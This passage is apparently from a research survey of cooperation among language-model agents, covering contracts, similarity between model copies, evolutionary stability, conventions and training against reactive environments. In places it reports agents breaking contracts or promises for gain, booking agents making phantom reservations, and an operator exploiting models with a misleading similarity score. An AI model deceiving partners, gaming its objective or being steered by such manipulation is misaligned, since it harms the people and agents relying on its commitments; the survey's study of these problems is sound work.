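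Reputation required the most interpretation. Uncertainty about the other players appeared in the models' reasoning for 58% of decisions, far more than under any other mechanism. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lower chance of further rounds tended to increase cooperation under reputation, the opposite of the theoretical prediction. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", or how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and what to do about it.

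He also cautions that CoopEval tested particular implementations, and others could produce a different ranking. Contracts and mediation may have succeeded because of the proposals and votes, while the reputation systems gave agents no way to agree on what counts as bad behaviour.

Contracts did worse than talk alone in Ng and Shen's marketplace, which supports this caution. Of 4,817 proposed contracts, agents rejected 723 and let 725 expire. Of the 3,330 that came due, the signers broke 21% despite the penalty. Ng and Shen also say that honest traders gained little from enforcement because they would have delivered anyway. In CoopEval, almost no agents cooperated without a mechanism, so contracts had far more room to increase cooperation.

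Some agents can also do badly even when the average payoff is high. In CoopEval's public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 from full cooperation. The margins of error are wide, but Tewolde and colleagues found Claude "overly nice" at times under contracts.

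### Contracts for real tasks

CoopEval's contracts could cover every case because each game had at most four possible moves per player. Real tasks are harder to specify. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) quotes the legal scholar Ian Macneil's remark that promises can never be a complete basis for dealing with the future.

Language models are not yet good at writing or keeping such contracts. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), they negotiated worse terms than a simple rule that makes gradual concessions, and they left out contingencies that ordinary language could have covered. They also broke contracts when doing so benefited them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that agents also bargain poorly when their positions are unequal.

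Better-drafted contracts might not be enough. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026), cited by Ng and Shen, proves that incomplete contracts leave a gap between what selfish agents achieve and the best possible outcome, and that agents can close it by caring about one another.

Huang and colleagues model an incomplete contract as one whose terms don't distinguish between certain situations, so the same rule applies to all of them. They assume that under any contract the agents could use, there are some situations in which no efficient outcome is an equilibrium. It follows immediately that selfish agents do worse on average than they could. The theorem is correct but adds little to this assumption, so its usefulness depends on when the assumption holds.

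A contract can fail to make cooperation the selfish choice if it can't distinguish defection from cooperation. Suppose an agent cooperates by reviewing a program carefully and defects by approving it unread. If both leave the same record, the contract pays the agent the same amount either way, and defecting still earns it 1 more. A contract can also fail if its penalties are capped too low. If the largest possible transfer in the prisoner's dilemma is 0.8, a lone defector keeps 2.2 and still prefers to defect.

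These conditions are realistic but not universal. A contract can work with imperfect evidence. Suppose the program is sound 90% of the time after a careful review and 60% of the time without one. A bonus of 4 for a sound program then gives a careful reviewer 1.2 more on average, which is more than the 1 it would save by defecting. Defecting remains the selfish choice only if the evidence is the same with or without a careful review, or if the group can't pay a large enough bonus.

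Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected more broadly in 1999 that agents that can't describe every future situation may still be able to write a contract about the payoffs, if they can foresee those payoffs and commit not to renegotiate. Huang and colleagues reply that other economists dispute whether real parties can make that commitment.

Caring about others closes the gap because it doesn't depend on evidence. Suppose each agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff of both. Defecting on a cooperator raises the agent's own payoff by 1 but lowers the total from 4 to 3, so cooperating is at least as good once λ reaches 1. The agent must still know which action is best for the group, as Huang and colleagues assume in their proof. They prove that enough concern for others works, but not that it is necessary. Better monitoring or larger penalties could also close the gap where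 they are available.

In their experiments, two agents played a prisoner's dilemma in which each also chose high or low effort. A contract could depend on whether an agent cooperated but not on its effort. The table gives the share of games that reached the best total outcome, averaged over five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast.

| Contract | Told to maximise own payoff | Told neither | Told to maximise the group's total |
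|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |
| Written but not enforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100% |
| Enforced by a program | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |

Selfish agents under enforced contracts mostly cooperated but skimped on effort. When there was no hidden effort, they trailed prosocial agents by 16 percentage points instead of about 60, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. This fits the theory, though the prosocial agents' near-perfect scores mostly show that models can follow an instruction to pick the best total.

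More surprisingly, the middle column shows that agents given neither instruction seldom reached the best outcome without a contract but usually did with one, even if nobody enforced it. Discussing and writing down an agreement seems to have been enough for them. Enforcement made a clear difference only for agents told to be selfish.

Enforcement can also lock in a bad agreement. When selfish agents shared a fishery whose growth rate was fixed, the stock lasted 8.3 months on average with enforced contracts and 6.2 without a contract. But the agents set their catch limits too low, and efficiency fell from 84% to 65%. They renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which a contract was clearly wasteful.

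A single selfish agent can exploit prosocial agents and bring down the group. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could read one another's code to check for prosociality before they work together. In their experiments, prosociality was only an instruction in the prompt, which an operator could delete after the check.

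## Do copies of one model cooperate more reliably than strangers?

A program that can read another program's code can be written to cooperate only with an identical copy. Copies of one language model can't inspect each other this way, but each may expect the other to reason as it does. Some decision theorists think this expectation can make cooperation the selfish choice, even in a single round with no contract or mediator.

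### The argument from similarity

In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. Suppose an agent believes its partner will make the same choice it does with probability p. It then expects 2p from cooperating and p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p from defecting, so cooperating is at least as good if p is 0.75 or more.

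Causal decision theorists reject this calculation because the agent's choice does not affect its counterpart's. Whatever the counterpart does, the agent gets 1 more by defecting. On this view, the two choices are correlated only because they share a cause. Similarly, if a gene caused both a taste for cigarettes and lung cancer, and smoking itself were harmless, smokers would get cancer more often, but quitting would not lower their risk.

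Evidential decision theorists reply that an agent should choose the action it would be most glad to learn it had taken. If its counterpart thinks alike, learning that it had cooperated would be evidence that the counterpart had too. This reply is particularly strong for software. Two copies that receive the same input and use no randomness must make the same choice, so neither can get the payoff of 3 for defecting alone. Copies also share the reasoning that produces the choice, whereas the gene in the smoking example acts outside the smoker's reasoning.

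Philosophers still disagree about whether an agent should cooperate with its copy, and the answer an agent accepts affects its payoff. Two perfect copies that accept the causal argument for defecting will both defect and receive 1 each. Their similarity makes them choose the same action, but that action can be either cooperation or defection.

The threshold also depends on what a counterpart does when it doesn't match the agent's choice. The 0.75 figure assumes it does the opposite. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, assume instead that it does what it would have done anyway, and find that a similarity of 0.5 is enough. If it would have defected, for example, cooperating at that similarity brings 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to the 1 that defecting always brings. Both thresholds require the counterpart to be at least 50 percentage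 points more likely to cooperate if the agent cooperates than if the agent defects.

In a public goods game with equally similar agents, the similarity needed to make contributing the better choice equals the continuation probability needed under grim trigger. Both reduce what a defector gains from the others' contributions, grim trigger because the others stop contributing once they respond, and similarity because some of them are likely to defect at the same time. The similarity threshold also levels off as the group grows, so similarity could in principle sustain cooperation in a large group.

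The argument is clearest in symmetrical situations, where it is obvious what acting alike means. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent may run on the same model, but neither can work out the other's offer from its own.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

An agent may not know how similar its counterpart is to itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns this as it plays. In most models of learning, an agent is separate from its environment, so it revises its beliefs about others only when it observes something. An "embedded Bayesian agent" assigns probabilities to whole universes, each of which describes the agent's own behaviour as well as everyone else's. When it considers cooperating, it gives more weight to universes in which it cooperates, and it predicts the others' behaviour from those. If many of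 those universes contain a copy of the agent, its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

In one of their examples, two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round, so threats about future rounds can't influence them. Neither knows that the other is a copy, but each gives this some probability and otherwise assumes that the other follows a strategy drawn at random. They begin by defecting unless that probability is already above 50%. They always make the same move, and each time they do, they grow more confident that they are copies. Once the probability passes 50%, both switch to cooperation in the same round and never go back.

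Whether the copies ever switch to cooperating depends on their starting beliefs. Suppose each agent starts with a 10% belief that the other is a copy. If it thinks 5% of random strategies would answer defection with defection forever, an endless run of mutual defection would push its belief that the other is a copy towards 69%, passing 50% along the way. If it thinks 20% would, that belief can't rise above 36%, and the two copies defect forever.

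Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents come arbitrarily close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does the best it can given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how the others' choices correlate with its own, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. The proof assumes that the game repeats forever, that agents see all past moves, and that they know their own payoffs. Each agent must also assign nonzero probability to the truth, including the truth about itself, and rule out no possible history.

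If the agents also start from the same beliefs, their behaviour approaches an "embedded equilibrium", in which they share a method for judging what would follow from a move that nobody makes. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once can be an embedded equilibrium, though it is never a Nash equilibrium.

The proof guarantees an equilibrium but not a good one, since permanent defection also qualifies. The belief that sustains cooperation may also go untested, because two agents that always cooperate never find out what would have happened if one had defected. A subjective equilibrium can therefore depend on the agents believing they are similar when they are not.

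Meulemans and colleagues use Occam's razor to argue that an agent should start with a high belief that others are copies of itself. A universe that contains the same agent twice has a description about half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity. Their ideal agent considers every computable universe, which no real computer could do, and favours those with short descriptions.

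Real models can behave similarly in simple settings. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on foundation models, the class that includes language models, consistently came to cooperate in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally. Those agents could infer their similarity from records of past play.

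### Kin, cells and teams

Relatives can cooperate without reasoning about similarity. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that natural selection favours helping a relative if the relative's benefit, multiplied by how closely the two are related, is greater than the helper's loss. Relatedness is about 0.5 for full siblings and 1 for identical twins. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating takes 1 from an agent and gives its counterpart 2, so Hamilton's rule requires relatedness above 0.5, the same threshold as Kundu and colleagues' for similarity.

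The cells of a human body are even closer relatives. They descend from one fertilised egg, and nearly all of them can pass their genes to the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm, so serving the body helps spread the genes they carry. Cancer begins when mutated cells defect, multiplying at the body's expense despite signals to stop. Their success is usually brief, because a cancer almost always dies with its host. Bodies also have defences against defection. Damaged cells often destroy themselves, and the immune system kills many of those that don't.

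Copies of a model share an origin and the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, much as the cells of a body share an origin and the same genes. Shared genes align the interests of cells because a gene spreads when its copies in other cells help the body reproduce. Copying a model creates no such link between agents' goals, which come largely from their instructions. Copies with different instructions can end up in conflict, as Anthropic's agents did when each had to translate the same program into a different language.

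Cancer is a better comparison. A misleading message or a corrupted memory can make one copy work against the group, much as a mutation can make a cell cancerous. Checking that the agent still runs the right model wouldn't reveal the change, because its weights would be the same.

Training on a shared team reward comes closer to what unites the cells of a body, because each agent can gain only through the group's success. If both players in the prisoner's dilemma receive their combined payoff, cooperating earns 4 instead of 3 when the other cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 when the other defects. Each player then does better by cooperating whatever the other does, even if the two are not alike. Kundu and colleagues prove more generally that when two agents play a symmetrical game with identical payoffs, the best strategy that both could follow is stable at every level of similarity, including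 zero.

This mechanism worked well in Jha and colleagues' message-passing task, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that each agent's reward also depends on its teammates' luck. If luck adds the same amount of variation to every agent's results, the shared reward in a team of a hundred is about ten times as noisy as an individual reward, so training needs roughly a hundred times as many examples to detect the same improvement by one agent.

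The other weakness is that the shared reward ends with training, after which an operator can instruct the same model to compete with its former teammates. Habits learned in training may persist, but even during training on shared rewards, Zarov and colleagues' model contributed much less when agents couldn't punish one another.

### What models do when told they are alike

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models on a single prisoner's dilemma, sampling each decision ten times. They told each model to maximise its own points, and varied how similar they said the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time, as Tewolde and colleagues had found for recent models.

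Six of the nine models always defected when the reported similarity was 0% and always cooperated once it reached a level between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%, reasoning that both agents would see that defecting always gives a higher payoff. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of cases at a similarity of 80%, but in none at higher similarities.

The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs and seldom about the group's welfare. The theory also predicted how they would respond to different stakes. When cooperating gave the other agent 5 or 10 instead of 2, the theoretical similarity threshold for cooperation fell from 50% to 20% or 10%. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 then cooperated almost fully at 10% to 30% similarity.

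But the source of a score had little effect on how the models responded to it. In one version, the prompt described the score as a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls assigned to the two agents, which provide no information about either agent.

| Model | Cooperation with one other agent | Cooperation with two other agents | Response to a score from random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Rises to 100% | High from 60% similarity | Still cooperates as the score rises |
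| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70%, then falls to zero | None | Still cooperates as the score rises |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Rises to 100% | Never above 42% | Mostly ignores the score |
| Gemma 4 | Rises to 100% | Only at 100% similarity, and at most 42% | Mostly ignores the score |

Even DeepSeek cooperated in about 25% of cases, and Gemma in about 67%, when the random score reached 100%. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When the prompt described the agents as a certain percentage "different" instead of "similar", Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only at 0% different. Because a high score can lead models to cooperate, an operator could exploit them by attaching one to an agent that always defects.

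Incentives alone can't explain the weak results with two other agents. That test used the three-player public goods game with r = 1.5, which has the same theoretical threshold as the prisoner's dilemma, 0.5. The reasoning seems to have been harder for the models when there were more agents to consider.

Kundu and colleagues then calculated similarity scores from how often models gave the same answers to real questions. On CoopEval's scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (universal cooperation), the models averaged 0.73 when the scores were based on moral dilemmas, 0.71 with personality questions and 0.43 with puzzles about decision theory. With very hard academic questions they averaged only 0.02, because their answers differed so much. When the models instead judged their similarity from one another's answers and explanations, the average for the hard questions was 0.62, evidently because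 they considered themselves alike even when their answers differed.

Kundu and colleagues rank the best of the calculated scores, 0.73, second among the mechanisms tested so far, just above mediation. But they appear to compare results from the prisoner's dilemma with averages over all four games in CoopEval. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma alone, repetition, mediation and contracts all scored higher, between 0.77 and 0.84.

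A partner's predictability may matter more than whether it is a copy. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. Models cooperated as much with strangers as with copies when the partner's choices matched their own. This kind of cooperation may also become more common as models become more capable. In an Anthropic evaluation cited by Kundu and colleagues, more capable models were more favourable to evidential decision theory.

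### When every copy makes the same move

Anthropic found that agents running on the same model tend to act alike, even when they have a vast range of options. In one experiment, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch of the code called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents gave their first story the same title. When a group of agents each had to create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

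In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy, but this didn't protect cooperation. They then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their scores. By reasoning evidentially, each agent could have recognized that its own defection would probably coincide with everyone else's.

Acting alike helps when agents have to agree on something, such as a file format, but it hurts when they need to do different things. Suppose three agents must each take a different one of three tasks without communicating. If they choose at random, they succeed 22% of the time. If they are copies that reason identically and don't randomise, they all choose the same task and fail. Giving each agent a different number in advance solves the problem.

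The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue had a similar problem, because asking more often helps an agent only if the others don't do the same.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied crowding among seven agents that repeatedly chose whether to try to use a shared resource. The agents ran on very small language models, such as GPT-2, which forecast demand from recent rounds. If demand stayed within capacity, agents that tried to use the resource gained a point and the rest lost one. If demand exceeded capacity, the scores reversed. Johnson varied the capacity from one to six places and compared identical agents with diverse ones, with and without learning.

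When a resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, identical agents that didn't learn overloaded it least. Johnson therefore recommends identical, cheap software for seven electric cars that share two charging stations. But his calculation assumes that each agent independently flips a coin weighted by the ratio of capacity to population. The agents share a rule but don't act in unison, so the result is better evidence that independent randomness reduces overloading than that using copies does.

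Calculations also showed that identical agents that did learn performed worst when the resource was scarce, because they could all move together. When the resource had room for more than about half the agents, diverse agents that learned did best and almost never overloaded it.

### Shared errors

Copies also gain less from pooling their judgments. In the earlier jury example, voting raised the accuracy of eleven independent agents from 60% to 75%. If the eleven always give the same answer, the majority is no more accurate than a single agent. If they share an answer on half the questions and answer the rest independently, the majority is right 68% of the time, and adding more copies cannot raise this above 80%.

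Copies can also fail at the same time. Suppose ten agents check a program and each has a 5% chance of missing a certain flaw. All ten miss it about once in ten trillion cases if their errors are independent, but once in twenty if their errors are identical, even though each agent is equally accurate in both cases. Similarly, a navigation team whose members all misread the same landmark in the same way would lose much of the protection that Hutchins observed.

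Using models from different developers should help, though they may be less different than they seem. Kundu and colleagues cite research showing that models from different companies make correlated errors. In their own comparison of five models, similarity scores based on matching answers were at least 62% on three of the four question sets, all except the one made up of very hard academic questions.

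This suggests that the members of a mixed group might be similar enough in their moral judgments to cooperate, yet different enough on hard questions to correct one another. They would need to base their trust on evidence of how their partners behave rather than on how often their answers agree. Most of the models tested showed little sign of making that distinction.

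## Does cooperation survive selection, learning and newcomers?

A group of agents rarely stays the same for long. Users switch to models that earn more, developers retrain their agents, and new agents join. The Nash condition doesn't cover what happens when the mix of strategies in a population changes.

### Cooperators who never punish

Biologists studying animal conflict devised the standard test. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers playing any other strategy would earn less than the residents and die out. Formally, S is stable if every alternative M either does worse against S than S does, or does equally well against S but does worse against M than S does.

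Replicator dynamics, with which Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching between models, describes how the mix changes. If xᵢ is the share of the population playing strategy i, fᵢ is that strategy's average payoff and f̄ is the average for the whole population, then

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

and a strategy spreads for as long as it earns more than average.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. This example assumes a continuation probability of 0.9, so a match lasts ten rounds on average. Reciprocators play tit for tat: they cooperate first, then copy their partner's last move. The table gives the average total payoff of the strategy on the left.

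| | Against a reciprocator | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a permanent defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | 20 | 20 | 9 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Permanent defector | 12 | 30 | 10 |

A permanent defector that enters a population of reciprocators earns 12 while everyone else earns 20, so it dies out. An unconditional cooperator earns 20 too, so the share of unconditional cooperators can drift up or down by chance. Once they make up more than 44% of the population, a rare defector averages more than 20 and begins to spread. The unconditional cooperators then disappear, because they lose the most to defectors. Reciprocators recover if they make up more than a ninth of the remaining agents, and otherwise defection takes over.

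Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that every pure strategy, meaning one that doesn't randomise, has this weakness. For any such strategy, there are others that behave identically when they meet it and differ only in situations that never come up between them. Selection can't remove these others, and a third strategy may later create a situation where the difference matters.

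Occasional mistakes can solve the problem, because they make those situations come up. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that when errors are always possible, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. For example, if an agent that defects by accident accepts one round of punishment without retaliating, its partner gets 3 in that round by punishing and only 2 by forgiving. Unconditional cooperators therefore earn less and no longer spread by random drift. Permanent defection also meets the condition for stability, so mistakes don't guarantee cooperation.

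*A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993) reports simulations in which another simple strategy did unexpectedly well. The strategy repeats its last move after a payoff of 2 or 3 and switches after 0 or 1. If one of two agents using it defects by accident, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the round after. Against an unconditional cooperator, an agent that defects by accident gets 3 and keeps defecting, which stops unconditional cooperators from spreading. But the strategy also cooperates with a permanent defector every other round. With the payoffs above, the defector averages 2, the same as from mutual cooperation, so the strategy is safe only if the reward for mutual cooperation is larger.

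This matters for AI agents because members of a cooperative group get little practice in dealing with defectors. If developers retrain agents on logs in which no agent had to punish another, the agents could lose the tendency to punish defectors without any drop in performance. Staging an occasional defection would test whether they still punish.

### The stag hunt

In some groups, members aren't tempted to defect as long as they trust the others to cooperate. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together and get 4 each, or each can catch a hare alone and get 3. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. For AI agents, the stag might be the report from the earlier example, which needs every agent's part, and the hare a smaller task that each can finish alone.

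If an agent believes its partner will join with probability p, joining yields 4p on average, so it is worthwhile when p is at least 0.75. If ten agents must all join and they decide independently, the other nine will all join with probability p⁹. For p⁹ to reach 0.75, p must be about 0.97. With a hundred agents, p must be about 0.997. Nobody gains by betraying the others in this game, but slight doubt about each member is enough to make joining a large project not worthwhile. Where a task allows it, dividing the ten agents into five independent pairs lowers the threshold to 0.75.

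Joining and staying out are both evolutionarily stable. Under replicator dynamics, in a large population whose members meet in random pairs, everyone ends up joining if more than 75% join at the start, and no one does if fewer join. The equilibrium the population reaches therefore depends on its history. The folk theorem similarly doesn't determine which equilibrium players reach in a repeated game.

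In 1993, H. Peyton Young and, separately, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob showed that rare random errors can determine which equilibrium a population settles into in the long run. Suppose 20 agents meet in random pairs, and each picks the best response to what the others did in the last round, except that it errs 1% of the time. If all are hunting stag, five errors in the same round are enough to switch the population to hare, which happens about once in 700,000 rounds. Switching back takes sixteen errors in the same round, which happens less than once in 10²⁸ rounds. The population therefore spends almost all its time hunting hare, even though everyone would be better off hunting stag.

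In games like this one, with two players and two strategies, the equilibrium that survives is called "risk-dominant". It is the one whose strategy an agent would choose if it thought its partner equally likely to join or stay out. Joining then yields 2 on average and staying out yields 3.

Rare errors can favour the better equilibrium. In a population of only reciprocators and permanent defectors, reciprocity is an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma above if δ is at least 0.5. If δ is more than about 0.67, meaning that agents expect more than three rounds together, reciprocity is also risk-dominant and errors favour it. Between these values, cooperation can last for a while, but errors will eventually undermine it.

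Trivedi and colleagues note that the time needed to reach the surviving equilibrium can grow exponentially with the population, so it may be too long to matter. With 200 agents instead of 20, about 50 would have to err at once to end the stag hunt, which will in practice never happen at a 1% error rate. A large population playing in pairs is therefore likely to stay wherever it starts, unless something other than independent errors moves it. For example, a fault shared by all copies of a model could produce 50 errors at once.

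### Teams that dissolve while the pattern lasts

A population can also be stable even if none of its teams are. *Non-Cooperative Dynamics of Multi-Agent Teams* (Axtell, 2002) models selfish agents that form teams because they can produce more together. Each team has exactly one Nash equilibrium, but that equilibrium can be dynamically unstable, meaning that small adjustments by the members lead away from it. Whether it is unstable depends on the team's size and how it divides its output.

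Teams can break up through free-riding of the kind Holmstrom analysed. A productive team attracts newcomers, and as it grows, each member keeps a smaller share of what its own effort adds. Members then work less, and the hardest workers gain by leaving. Axtell found that some teams last and others are short-lived, but in a sufficiently large population the overall pattern of teams stays steady while individual agents keep adapting. He concluded that equilibrium at the level of individual agents is a poor goal for designers of realistic multi-agent systems.

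Whether this kind of stability is enough for distributed cognition depends on where the group keeps its knowledge. If teams break up at random after ten days on average, a one-day task will probably be finished, but only 5% of teams will last long enough to finish a thirty-day task. Most long tasks will therefore fail if a team's knowledge exists only in its members' working memories, however steady the overall pattern is. The work can outlast the team if each team leaves a record that the next one can use, just as the ship's navigation in Hutchins's account continued while sailors came and went. But someone needs a reason to keep that record, and an agent that is about to leave has little reason to do so.

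### Language models under selection

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes ran an early test of selection among language models in 2024. Groups of twelve agents could donate resources to one another, and each recipient got twice what the donor gave up. After each generation, the richer half survived, and newcomers saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own. Over ten generations, donations rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet but not among those running GPT-4o.

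*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports bleaker results from a larger simulation. It had 512 users, each with an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Users gave their agents either selfish instructions or "collective" ones, which put the group first. The models wrote their strategies as short programs, which played three games for 20 rounds in groups of 4 or 64. After each generation, each user compared payoffs with a randomly chosen peer and tended to copy the peer's model and type of instructions if the peer had earned more.

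The table shows the results after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total payoff and 100% at the best.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Avoiding a disaster if half contribute | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource that regrows | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

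Small groups protected cooperation because chance sometimes put cooperators together. If half of all users give collective instructions, one in sixteen groups of four consists entirely of collective agents, and these groups do well enough that others copy their members. A group of 64 will almost never be all collective, so selfish agents nearly always have someone to exploit.

The difference also reflects a weaker incentive to contribute in the larger group. In the public goods game, the multiplier was 2 for both sizes, so a contributor got back half of its contribution in a group of four but only 3% in a group of 64. The programs saw only how many agents had cooperated in the last round. They couldn't talk, identify defectors, punish anyone or leave. When CoopEval's agents had contracts, mediators or repeated dealings, selection favoured the models that cooperated. Selection seems to strengthen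 whatever behaviour the rules make profitable, so a group needs rules that reward cooperation before users start choosing models by how much they earn.

### Conventions and the minorities that overturn them

Agents also have to agree on things like names and formats, where any choice works as long as they all make the same one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired agents at random from a population of 24 and had each pick one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five encounters, and nobody told them that they belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models tested, the whole population used the same letter by the fifteenth round, after about 30 encounters per agent. Populations of up to 200 also reached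 agreement.

To test how firmly such a convention holds, Ashery and colleagues let a population settle on one of two letters and then added agents that always used the other. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% of the population (one agent in 48) with Llama 3 70B to 67% with Llama 2 70B. It depended partly on which letter the population had settled on, since each model was biased toward one of the two. Populations running Llama 3.1 70B abandoned the weaker letter even without any added agents. Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%.

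Cooperation may be easier to overturn than to establish in this way. In a large population playing the stag hunt above, joining becomes the worse choice once committed loners make up slightly more than 25%, but it becomes the better choice only once committed joiners exceed 75%. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, no number of committed cooperators can make cooperation worthwhile for the others, who do better by exploiting them.

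Adding members can also change which convention wins. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured how four models respond to every possible memory in this game and used those responses to simulate populations of many sizes. Small populations could settle on either of two words, but above a certain size the same word won whenever the population agreed. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Sometimes the winner was the word that single agents favored less. With Llama 3.1 and one pair of words, this reversal appeared only in groups of six or more, so a trial with five agents would have given the wrong prediction for larger groups.

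The largest experiment of this kind reached 1,000 agents. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, which *Science Advances* published in revised form in 2026, gave each agent one of two arbitrary opinions. One agent at a time then saw everyone else's current opinion and chose again. If m is the share holding opinion A minus the share holding B, the probability that an agent chooses A is roughly

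½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of agents hold opinion A. With a β of 1, the next agent chooses A about 60% of the time, so the majority doesn't grow. With a β of 3.5, it chooses A 80% of the time, and the group soon agrees.

For most models, β fell as groups grew, while the β needed for full agreement rose. Agreement became impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups, so current models may well exceed the limits of these older ones.

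De Marzo acknowledged in an interview for *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) that this kind of agreement is far from cooperation. The agents had no memory, no conflicting interests and no right answer to find. Following the majority protects good and bad consensuses from newcomers equally well, since an agent with a β of 3.5 joins a unanimous group 99.9% of the time. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* mentions a follow-up study in which groups of agents agreed completely on wrong decisions.

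### When AI agents join human groups

Newcomers can also help cooperation. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) models a network of 800 places, each with four neighbours, and gives some of the places to bots. The people in the model played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and copied those who did well. A player who helped a neighbour lost 2 points for every 7 the neighbour gained, a loss slightly too large for cooperation to prevail without bots.

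Some bots cooperated with cooperators and defected against defectors. By Fu and colleagues' formula, cooperation becomes more common than defection once these bots fill about 5% of the network. Neutral bots, which gave their neighbours nothing, had to fill about 17%. They helped only by taking up space, which left defectors with fewer cooperators to exploit. With both kinds of bot, cooperation peaked when bots filled 40% to 50% of the network. Beyond that, they separated cooperators from one another and kept cooperation from spreading.

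These bots were fixed-rule programs, not language models. They followed the same rules whatever they earned, and nobody could replace them. Real AI agents have users who might replace a fair agent with a greedier one, as users did in Willis and colleagues' work. The model therefore shows how reliable agents could support cooperation, but not what would keep them reliable.

People may also treat AI agents differently from how they treat one another. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports an experiment in which 1,152 people played social dilemmas with language-model agents that had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents drew as much cooperation as human partners did, even though these agents sometimes broke promises to cooperate. So an agent that always cooperates is not necessarily the best newcomer, which is consistent with the trouble that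 unconditional cooperators cause among reciprocators.

### Agents that train against a world that reacts

Developers usually train an agent on data or tests that don't respond to it. Trivedi and colleagues argue that such training can defeat its own purpose, because people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour once the agent is in use. In their example, booking agents learn to reserve restaurant tables that nobody will use, restaurants respond by overbooking, and diners can't get tables at restaurants that are supposedly full.

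Trivedi and colleagues call an agent's training self-undermining when the change that most improves its score in training lowers its score in use. Suppose each extra phantom booking raises the agent's score by 1 according to past data, but restaurants respond in a way that lowers its score by 1.5. Training then encourages phantom bookings, and each one leaves the agent 0.5 worse off. They prove that this happens if the agent's gains depend on others not changing, if the others respond in their own interest, and if their responses hurt the agent enough. The last condition matters most. If the response lowered the score by only 0.5, the agent would still come out ahead, though the diners might not. They give many examples of people and firms adapting to algorithms, from search rankings to insurance, but seldom measure whether the harm from adaptation outweighed the original gain.

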